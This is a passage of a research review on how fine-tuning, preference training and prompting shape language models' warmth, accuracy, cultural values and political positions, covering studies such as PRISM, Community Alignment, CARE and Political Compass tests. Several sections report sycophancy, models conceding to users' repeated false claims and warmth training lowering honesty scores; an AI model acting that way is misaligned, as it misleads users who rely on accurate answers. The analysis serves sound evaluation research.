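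Shi and colleagues made one preliminary attempt to measure such drawbacks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 emotional messages, using a judge model instead of a simulated user. For each message, the model wrote eight candidates, each with a short analysis of the person's situation followed by a reply. The judge scored whether the analysis showed an understanding of the user, how warmly the reply was expressed, and whether it met an unspoken need. The empathy reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. Normalised scores of 1, 1 and 0.25, for example, give 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.75. A warm tone alone therefore could not earn full marks. Smaller terms penalised excessive length and rewarded general quality, including accuracy, which the judge assessed without a reference answer.

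The model's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its mathematics score stayed at 87%, but TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and MASK honesty from 26% to 20%. It departed from users' opinions slightly less often, 3.1% of the time compared with 3.6% before. These changes go in the same direction as those in the *Nature* paper, which used ShareGPT as training data, while this experiment did not. However, this was a single run on one model, and the drop on MASK amounts to about eight items. There was also no comparison run with a different reward, so it is unclear whether the changes came from rewarding empathy or from further training of any kind. Shi and colleagues, much like Ibrahim and colleagues, propose rewards that score empathy and correctness together, but neither group has tested one.

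### How far the results reach current models

All these experiments used models released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. The *Nature* study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the newest model Shi and colleagues trained dates from May 2025. Companies also use more elaborate training than either group could, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this may balance warmth and accuracy better. But small companies building companion apps may well fine-tune open models roughly as these experiments did.

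For newer systems, the closest evidence comes from prompting experiments. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a baseline system prompt and one instructing the model to put accuracy first. Under the baseline prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Seven of the eight failed to acknowledge the user's feelings properly in at most 5.5% of cases.

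The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in every model. It also made seven of the eight, all except Kimi K3, significantly worse at acknowledging feelings, and about half of the new failures were severe. The prompt's wording does not fully explain this side effect. In a smaller test with four assistants, a three-sentence accuracy prompt had the same effect on three of them, and a prompt that expressly permitted warmth still had it on two.

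Models instructed to be accurate became less warm, the reverse of the pattern in the fine-tuning studies. This suggests that the two traits are still linked in current models, at least when a developer's instructions ask for one and neglect the other. Because Pulipaka and colleagues changed only the prompt, their results do not show how warmth training would affect the accuracy of a 2026 model.

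## Training on preference data: whose judgements the model learns

The warmth experiments mostly trained models to imitate replies. In preference training, models learn instead from raters' choices between replies, which works well when the raters agree. They often disagree about manners, religion and politics, and then the result depends on who the raters were, which replies they could choose from, and how the training combined their choices.

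### From choices to a reward, and from a reward to a new model

A rater reads a message x and two replies, A and B, and picks one. Most methods interpret this choice with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each reply a score r, called its reward, and assumes that only the difference between the scores matters:

P(rater picks A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model is a language model that outputs this score instead of text. Training adjusts its weights until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The model can then score replies that nobody has rated.

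Next, the developer trains the chat model, which researchers call the policy (π), to earn high rewards without moving too far from the starting model (π_ref). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the usual objective:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's, and is zero if they are identical. The penalty weight β sets the price of each departure. Without the penalty, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply. With it, the best policy is

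π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), and a small β magnifies small differences in reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. Solving the last formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Both replies in a comparison answer the same message, so the Z(x) terms cancel when this goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a chosen reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, the quantity to minimise is

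−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each step makes the chosen reply more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. DPO is much simpler to run, but it aims at the same optimum and so treats minority preferences the same way.

### How a 30% minority disappears

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer direct feedback and 30% always prefer indirect feedback. In the pooled data the direct reply wins 70% of the time, so the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that uses both styles equally, the optimal policy favours the direct style by exp(gap/β) = (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The model would give indirect feedback about once in 4,800 replies, even though 30% of raters prefer it. A 55–45 split would become roughly 88–12.

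*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* derives the general rule that the final probability is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β), where p is the preference share, and notes that typical settings raise p to the 10th or 100th power. Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, so the example shows the optimum of the objective and not what every model does.

Setting β to 1 would reproduce the 70–30 split, which is distributional pluralism, but it would also preserve the raters' mistakes. If 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would, after training with β = 1, still give the wrong one 5% of the time. Developers have good reason to sharpen that preference, but the standard objective also sharpens preferences on matters of taste.

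The starting model's habits can also outweigh the raters' preferences. If it uses the direct style 99% of the time, β is 1, and 70% of raters prefer the indirect style, the trained model would still favour directness by about 42 to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

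Pooling also hides the kind of disagreement. If every rater wavered and picked the direct reply 70% of the time, the reward gap would still be 0.85, though no rater would mind much which style the model used. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one approach, distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single number.

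### PRISM: keeping a record of who chose what

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, the participant rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the top-rated model. To bring out disagreement, the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about topics that divide the participant's community.

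Participants disagreed about replies even when they had asked the same thing. In one group of near-identical openings, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked "Does God exist?" Model rankings also varied by location. Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7B fell seven in Asia. Some of this variation is noise, since random samples of 100 people were enough to change the order of the top ten. Participants in different places may also have raised different topics.

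The researchers then simulated panels of raters, with each panel picking one model for everybody. Larger representative panels mostly made better choices than small ones. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US sample as a whole slightly better than representative panels did, but left non-white participants worse off. No model was the favourite of most participants, and even the most popular one in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models they were shown, usually four.

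Not all this variation can be attributed to values. On average, participants scored the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100, but scored the importance of a model reflecting their values at only 54, and individual scores for this varied widely. PRISM is also only in English, and its system prompts limited replies to 50 words, which left little room for tact or for several sides of an argument.

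### Community Alignment: giving raters something to choose between

Even a diverse group of raters can only choose from the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the ratings cannot reveal that some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith.

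In one survey, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each saw 20 everyday prompts with four replies per prompt. Three replies were hand-picked, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced, and the fourth was Llama-3.3-70B's default reply. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. One contrasts secular-rational with traditional values, and the other self-expression with "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security. In every country, people's scores varied widely on both dimensions. All 21 language models tested, answering in English, clustered at the secular and self-expressive end, in a region that covered 41% of the human scores.

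That figure probably overstates the mismatch somewhat. Each participant's position is based on about 14 choices, minus any in which they picked the default Llama reply, which the main analysis excluded. Participants' positions therefore vary more by chance than those of the models, whose scores are averaged over all the relevant prompts.

The evidence that candidate replies lack variety is clearer. Developers usually get candidates by running a model several times with some randomness. On average, 15% of sets of four replies included a traditional one and 30% included a survival-oriented one. More randomness did not reliably help, because replies can be worded differently and still express the same values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single answer. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the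 share with a survival-oriented reply rose to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

The researchers then tested whether this variety improves training. They compared PRISM's original replies from 21 models with ordinary and varied samples that one Llama model produced for the same prompts. GPT-4o picked the replies that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its picks. When trained on picks from PRISM's replies or the ordinary samples, the models beat their untuned versions at expressing the value only about as often as chance. When trained on picks from the varied samples, they won around 70% to 90% of the time.

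GPT-4o both chose the training replies and graded the results. This isolates the effect of the candidate replies, but it replaces human raters with a much more consistent one. A model asked for "diverse values" may also write a caricature of a traditional reply, which traditional users would not choose.

Zhang and colleagues used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM has one rater per prompt, so Community Alignment is much better for checking whether people disagree about the same item.

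### Teaching a culture from surveys, stories and ratings

Existing surveys are a cheaper source of people's judgements than new ratings. *CultureLLM* (2024) took questions from the World Values Survey, generated reworded versions that kept each culture's answer, and fine-tuned a separate model for each culture to imitate those answers.

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn from this. For each of ten cultures, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on or off. Each adapter then judged whether texts from all ten cultures were offensive. If the Korean adapter had learned something specific to Korean culture, it should do best on the Korean texts.

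Their distinctiveness score is each adapter's result on its own culture divided by the best result any adapter achieved on that culture, averaged over the cultures. After training on the survey, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.76, so adapters for other cultures often did better than the matching one. The researchers then added Wikipedia articles and NormAd, a collection of everyday situations illustrating local norms. Each cell below gives results for the survey alone, the survey with NormAd, and all three sources.

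| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (0 to 1) | 0.76 / 0.89 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 0.94 / 0.86 |
| Offensive-language test (0 to 100) | 30 / 41 / 38 | 39 / 40 / 38 | 48 / 48 / 44 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (0 to 100) | 43 / 50 / 53 | 45 / 55 / 65 | 68 / 68 / 67 |

Adding situations raised distinctiveness in all three models, but only Llama gained much. Adding Wikipedia as well removed the gain, which seems to conflict with the abstract's claim that narratives improve distinctiveness "consistently". Situations plausibly help because they connect values to behavior. A survey answer such as "family is very important" does little to help a model judge whether a particular remark about someone's mother is an insult.

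However, the distinctiveness score is flawed, because ten identical adapters would all tie for best and score a perfect 1. A low score shows that training failed to specialise the adapters, but a high score, like Qwen's, could mean that they hardly differ.

Training on the survey also somewhat reduced factual performance. The instruction-tuned Llama's MMLU score fell from 45 to 43 on average, and the untuned version's fell from 35 to 23 with the English adapter. Part of the decline is due to answer format. Gemma scored only 8 after training on NormAd alone, and Adilazuarda and colleagues suspect that it had become worse at following instructions. Format can also make training look more effective than it is. Survey training halved the instruction-tuned Llama's unusable answers on the offensiveness test but did not raise its score.

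*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) trains models on simulated social conversations. It still measures success with the World Values Survey, as does *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), but the survey is a weak test of how a model treats people.

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to score replies from nine models between 1 and 10 for cultural fit. Their dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, covering subjects such as proverbs, etiquette and things locals take for granted. The researchers trained smaller models with DPO on the best and worst reply to each question, then had GPT-4o score new answers against human-written references.

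On Chinese questions, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.8 to 4.9, Gemma-2-9B from 6.5 to 6.9, Qwen2.5-7B from 7.3 to 7.6, and Mistral-7B from 3.5 to 3.6. Training the models to imitate good answers worked less well, leaving Llama at 3.8 and lowering Qwen to 5.4. The models seem to learn something from comparisons with bad replies that they don't learn from good examples alone.

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training strengthens models that already have knowledge of a culture and does little for those that don't. Llama doesn't fit this conclusion well, since it started almost as low as Mistral and gained the most. Their Japanese results support the claim better. A version of Llama with extra training on Japanese text scored 5.7, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. Preference training then added only 0.3, so most of the improvement came from the added knowledge.

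It is also unclear how much the cultural content of the ratings mattered. In Chinese, CARE mostly did better than general-purpose preference data. In Arabic, CARE raised Llama's score to 3.87, while a translated general-purpose set raised it to 3.88.

Only nine people did the main rating, and they agreed closely, partly because Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial topics. CARE can therefore teach a model what most people in a place would recognise as normal, but little about the questions that divide them.

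### Reward models that lean left after training on facts

Raters' politics may bias a reward model. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The paper also found a political lean when raters' politics were not a possible source.

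The researchers then trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of the Pythia model and four datasets, which covered science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and very basic facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and this bias was usually stronger in larger models.

Political content made up about 2% of one training dataset and under 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found, so it was not the obvious cause of the political lean. They also trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style. A shared style could explain the lean for the dataset of basic facts but not for the other three. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed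 on taxes and the death penalty.

These results do not show that left-leaning statements are truer. A language model wrote the political statements and may have made one side sound more like a textbook. The largest Pythia model had 6.9 billion weights, and Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, so the effect on a chat model's replies remains unknown.

Later work suggests that pretraining may be another source of the lean. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favour different values even when the preference data are the same. Training on facts may therefore bring out associations that Pythia had already learned in pretraining, a possibility that Fulay and colleagues also raise. The 2026 paper did not repeat their experiment, so this is only a possible explanation. Chat models also show variation between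 topics. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that find a left lean and some that find smaller effects or right-leaning answers on particular issues.

A developer could reward balance directly. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a judge model rates bias from 1 to 5, and the reward is 4 at the balanced midpoint and 1 at either end. This makes the judge model's idea of balance the standard. The reward could also encourage false balance on questions with a settled answer.

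### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

The 30% who want indirect feedback would be better served if the model learned a second reward for them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual method, which groups raters by demographics or by their pattern of choices and fits a reward to each group. Grouping by demographics risks stereotyping.

Learning from each person's own choices avoids this, but one person supplies few comparisons. Many methods therefore share components between people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits K common reward functions V and gives each rater n a set of weights that add up to 1:

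r_n(x, y) = w_n1 · V_1(x, y) + … + w_nK · V_K(x, y)

If V_1 rewards directness and V_2 indirectness, the majority in the earlier example would have weights near (1, 0) and the minority near (0, 1). The system needs only enough comparisons from a new user to estimate that user's weights. But it can learn the components only if the original raters differ enough, a condition that *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines. If all the raters preferred directness, the system could not learn V_2.

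A person's preferences also vary with the occasion. Someone may want blunt comments on a spreadsheet but a gentle reply after a bereavement. *EpiPersona* (2026) tries to separate stable preferences from feedback specific to one episode.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists several ways to make a user's personal reward affect the replies, from training a separate model for each user to having one shared model write several candidates and choosing the one that the reward scores highest. The last method is simple, but it fails if none of the candidates suits the user, which Zhang and colleagues found to be common.

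Sometimes one model must serve everybody. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that under some conditions the best single policy maximises the average reward across types of user, and that finding it may require knowing which rater belongs to which type. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) surveys other methods that give priority to the worst-off group. Suppose each group in the 70–30 example is satisfied only when it gets its own style. If we ignore the penalty, a model that maximises the average would always be direct, while one that protects the worse-off group would use each style half the time. More preference data would not settle which approach is fairer.

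Personalisation is also still unreliable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of replies that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet one user's needs, and reports that leading models struggle. Because general quality is equal within each pair, the test cannot measure how much personalisation reduces accuracy. The reduction could be considerable for a user who likes being agreed with, since a reward fitted to their choices would favour sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues warn more generally that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests.

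### Ratings of a reply and the course of a conversation

PRISM's conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and Community Alignment's ran for two to four. CARE and the survey-trained adapters used single questions. Paid participants rated the replies soon after reading them, and the researchers had often suggested the topics. A rater can judge whether a message to a colleague in Thailand looks tactful, but can't know whether the colleague took offence.

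Comparing replies one at a time can also miss problems that build up over a long conversation. Suppose a user keeps repeating a false claim, and at each turn the rater slightly prefers the reply that concedes a little more. Each choice could seem reasonable on its own, but after twenty turns the model would have abandoned a correct answer. PRISM is especially uninformative about later turns, because after the first turn participants compared two replies from the same model, which tended to be similar. Feedback buttons in products such as ChatGPT collect reactions from real use, but a thumbs-up usually applies to a single reply too.

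## Questionnaires: cultural values and political positions

Surveys can be used to test a model as well as to train one. Researchers ask the model the survey questions and compare its answers with people's. Some researchers measure how close the answers come to a country's averages, and others use a scoring formula to place the model on a political map. Survey organisations have already questioned hundreds of thousands of people, so one study can cover a hundred countries.

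Questionnaires rely on an assumption from social science that an answer to a survey question reflects something lasting about the respondent. This assumption is doubtful for language models, because their answers can change when a question is presented differently but keeps the same meaning.

### Telling a model which country it comes from

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues asked five OpenAI models ten survey questions on topics such as happiness, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Social scientists use people's answers to these questions to place countries on a map with the same two axes Zhang and colleagues used, survival versus self-expression values and traditional versus secular values. Tao and colleagues placed 107 countries and the models on this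 map and measured the distances between them.

When GPT-4o was told to answer as an average human being, its answers were 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. The researchers then tried cultural prompting, telling the model it was an average human being born and living in a particular country. They averaged the results over ten wordings of each instruction, except for GPT-3, which had only one.

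| Model | Average distance, neutral prompt | Average distance, cultural prompt | Countries where the distance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Cultural prompting worked very well for Jordan, where GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for 31 of the 107 countries, it either didn't help or increased the distance. The distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the distance from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Having almost no room to improve on Finland doesn't explain why telling the model to be Finnish moved it so far away. The prompt also increased the distance from Taiwan, which wasn't close to begin with, from 2.40 to 3.94.

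A developer therefore can't assume that adding the user's country to a system prompt will help. The map's two axes also capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model could match a country's position and still get many individual answers wrong.

### Anthropological prompting

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) compared models with individual survey respondents instead of national averages. The researchers selected 303 Egyptian and 303 American participants, matched on sex, age, social class, education and marital status. A model received each participant's profile and answered 30 questions as that person. An answer earned full credit for matching the participant's own and partial credit for coming close. For example, an answer one step away on a four-option scale earned two-thirds. The researchers left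 out questions that the matched Egyptian and American had answered identically. Across four models, the average score was 59% for the Americans and 47% for the Egyptians.

To narrow this gap, they proposed anthropological prompting, which instructs the model to reason before it answers, like an anthropologist who has spent a long time among the people being studied. The prompt directs the model to consider how insiders and outsiders see a culture, as well as the person's economic position, values and experiences.

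In English, this raised GPT-3.5's score on the Egyptian survey from 48.3% to 51.0%, and its share of exact matches from 24.4% to 28.4%. It also made scores more equal across social classes and education levels. The gain is small, and asking the ordinary questions in Arabic instead of English had raised the score about as much, from 47.1% to 50.2%. The experiment also didn't test having the model reason first without the anthropology, so the reasoning alone may account for the improvement.

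### More countries and newer models

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested five American and five Chinese models on 20 countries. It used the Values Survey Module, a 24-question survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The models gave similar answers for different countries, clustered around moderate values.

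Simple accuracy is misleading here, since India was the best-matched country mainly because its values are close to the international average. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divide a country's distance from that average by the models' error for the country. By their published formula, a model that gave the international average for every country would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, meaning that the international average would have been more accurate for them than the models' attempts to answer as a local.

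The effect of cultural prompts also depends on their language. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), cultural prompts for the United States and China reduced the total distance from the two countries by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Simplified Chinese.

Newer models are not clearly easier to steer. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models on six countries, and cultural prompting reduced the total distance from those countries for seven of the models. GPT-4, from 2023, came closest to the six countries overall. The much newer GPT-5 strongly matched only the United States, where prompting reduced its distance slightly, from 87 to 83.

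### Reversing the answer options

These comparisons are informative only if a model gives much the same answer when the question changes in form but not in meaning. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, using 180 four-option opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. The study reversed the order of the options and separately varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of its choice.

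One question asks how important religion is in the respondent's life. In one version, 1 means "very important" and 4 means "not at all important"; the other version reverses the scale. A model that replies "2" both times has called religion "rather important" in the first version and "not very important" in the second. On a common scale from 0 (very important) to 1 (not at all important), its answer has moved from 0.33 to 0.67.

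Khan and colleagues found that people's answers vary between the 15 countries with a standard deviation of 0.114. The model in the example moved by 0.33, almost three times as much, because of a change in option order, which should not matter. A researcher who had used only one version could easily have mistaken this effect for a cultural difference.

The published results average such shifts over all 180 questions, which is a harder test. For the average to reach 0.114, about one answer in three would have to move one step in the same direction. Changing the format often had a larger effect than this, and all five models changed their answers significantly.

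The benchmark describes the typical spread among countries, so two very different countries may be much further apart on a question like religion. Khan and colleagues also did not ask people the reversed questions, and people's answers can depend on the order of options too. Their result shows that format can outweigh national differences in models' answers, but not that models are more sensitive to format than people are.

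The answers depend on which options are offered as well as on their order. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used questions that forced GPT-4o to choose, and reported that it values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

### Cover letters with different cultural tones

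A model might give unstable answers about its values and still behave consistently in a practical task. To test this, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, without changing the content. They made 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions and asked the five models which letters they preferred. They then varied the rating scale, the role assigned to the model, whether it saw the letters together or separately, and whether it had to give reasons.

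Asking for reasons had the largest effect. It shifted the preference between long-term and short-term letters by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted the preference between letters with different attitudes to hierarchy by only 0.015. Changing from a four-point to a five- or six-point scale shifted preferences by less than 0.09. Of the 24 combinations of a dimension and a change in method, 14 showed a statistically significant effect.

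Some of the changes were also less trivial than the paper suggests. It treats the roles of hiring manager, career coach and job applicant as interchangeable for judging a letter, but the hiring manager's prompt mentions an organisation "focused on improvement and progress". That is a sensible reason to prefer a long-term outlook, the dimension on which changing roles had the largest effect.

### Predicting some values from others

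Researchers often test a few values and draw conclusions about a model's culture as a whole. Khan and colleagues tested this inference by having models answer the Values Survey Module for 65 countries. They grouped the countries by similarity on all of the survey's six dimensions, then regrouped them on only some of the dimensions and checked how well the groupings agreed.

Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and above 0.8 with most of them, where 1 means identical groupings. It rose partly because a grouping based on five dimensions shares most of its data with one based on six. Human survey data also showed poor agreement with few dimensions. A country's position on one or two dimensions does little to predict its position on the rest, so a narrow questionnaire would be a poor guide to a model's cultural values even if the model's answers were perfectly stable.

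### Whether better prompts fix the problem

Khan and colleagues then asked each model to answer the opinion questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. They adapted a short persona prompt from AlKhamissi and colleagues, without the full anthropological instructions. They also used DSPy, a program that tries many prompts and keeps the one that works best. DSPy chose the prompt using half of the questions, with people's answers as examples, and the researchers tested that prompt on the other half.

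With the short prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. With the optimised prompt, it was 1.94 times. Survey results from another country would therefore usually predict Jordanian opinion better than a model told to answer as a Jordanian.

The figure of 6.14 looks too large. If 0.114 is the spread between countries on a typical question, two countries differ by about 0.16, and six times that is almost the whole scale. A model could be that far off only by choosing the opposite extreme nearly every time. The researchers may have calculated the two figures differently, but the ratio of 1.94 is easier to believe.

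Models have to pick whole options, while national averages fall between them. This rounding can't explain even the lower ratio, because a model that always picked the nearest option would never be more than 0.17 from the average. A more serious gap is that Khan and colleagues don't report how much individuals differ from their national average. A real Jordanian would also differ from the Jordanian average, perhaps by a lot.

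Their finding is compatible with the improvement Tao and colleagues reported, because a prompt can move a model's answers closer to a country's and still leave them further away than those of neighbouring countries. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) supports both points. It used the same optimiser on open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and tested the resulting prompts on countries left out of the optimisation. The prompts gave a better average match than ordinary cultural prompting, but still failed for some countries.

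### The Political Compass

Political questionnaires have the same problem. The best-known is the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four answer options, none of them neutral. A formula turns the answers into a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

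In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given this test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues left out the forcing instruction, all ten models they tested often failed to pick an option, and several never picked one. In a sample of 100 such replies, the model stressed in 95 that it could not express an opinion, and gave arguments for both sides in 63. Only 6 were refusals. Setting out both sides of a contested political question may be the right response for a chat assistant, but the test cannot score it.

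To force the models to choose an answer, the researchers tried increasingly strong instructions, including a claim that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

Small changes in wording also shifted the scores of the models that did answer. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Mistral-7B's scores shifted by a similar distance. Both models' shifts were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

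Even so, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test partly by citing evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. The direction of a model's lean seems more reliable than its exact position. But a developer trying to make a model more balanced needs to know whether a two-point change is real, and a single run of the test can't show that.

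### Averaging over hundreds of formats

If each format pushes the answer in its own direction, averaging over many formats should cancel much of the error. In September 2026, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues applied this idea to the Political Compass in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each model, version and persona, they sampled 300 combinations of features such as language (one of 14), instruction wording, answer labels and option order.

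They also recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the four options, not just its top choice. This lets them split the uncertainty about a model's position C into two parts:

Var(C) = average over formats of Var(C | format) + variance over formats of E(C | format)

The first part is large if the model's answers are split between options within a single format, and the second is large if its expected position changes from one format to another.

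This helps explain some of the instability that Khan and colleagues found, since they set their models to always give the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives "rather important" a probability of 51% and "not very important" 49%, and a change of format reverses the two figures. The probabilities barely change, but the recorded answer changes by a whole step. Debevc and colleagues found that always taking the most probable answer hides how close the probabilities are and makes the model appear sensitive to the prompt.

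Their balanced design also removes a serious bias. With the options in the usual order, a model that always chose the first one would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which is distinctly authoritarian. Averaging over reversed orders and labels moves its score back to the centre, but it also makes a model that ignores the statements look moderate. The smallest Gemma model landed near the centre for this reason, and its individual answers pointed left or right no more consistently than chance.

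Most of the larger models leaned libertarian-left on average. Changing the language typically moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually left its personas in the same positions relative to one another. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models apply much the same political outlook in every language, with some drift, rather than reasoning differently for each culture.

### Measurement and steering

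Averaging over question formats makes the measurement more precise. If a model's position varies across independent formats with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 300 formats has a standard error of about 0.06. But a user asks in one language and one wording, so the position they see still varies with a standard deviation of 1 point.

The average also depends on which formats it includes. In a separate English experiment, the models wrote a free reply before choosing an option. An instruction to accept each statement's premise without a "safety filter" moved them 0.6 to 3.1 points toward the authoritarian end. It is debatable whether that instruction is a rewording of the question or a different request. When Qwen models reasoned at length before replying, their positions were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than in the multiple-choice test. The Qwen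 figures are rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the two procedures.

Averaged scores give mixed evidence about steering, but they clearly show that political personas change the larger models' answers. Gemma-3-12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist. This range of over 14 points is far larger than any drift caused by language or wording.

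But averaging over prompt formats can't correct answers that are consistently wrong. When Debevc and colleagues asked models to answer as an authoritarian left-winger, all but the smallest models gave left-wing answers on 74% of the economic statements but authoritarian answers on only 48% of the social ones, slightly below chance. They rarely refused. Gemma-3-27B, for example, rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation. Testing more formats would only confirm that the models fail to adopt the persona. Tao and colleagues had likewise averaged over ten wordings, and GPT-4o's answers still moved away from Finland's.

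National cultures are also harder to imitate than political extremes. A model needs only a crude idea of a Marxist and a free-marketeer to tell them apart, but the average answers of real countries are often close together, so imitating one country takes more precision than these prompts have achieved.

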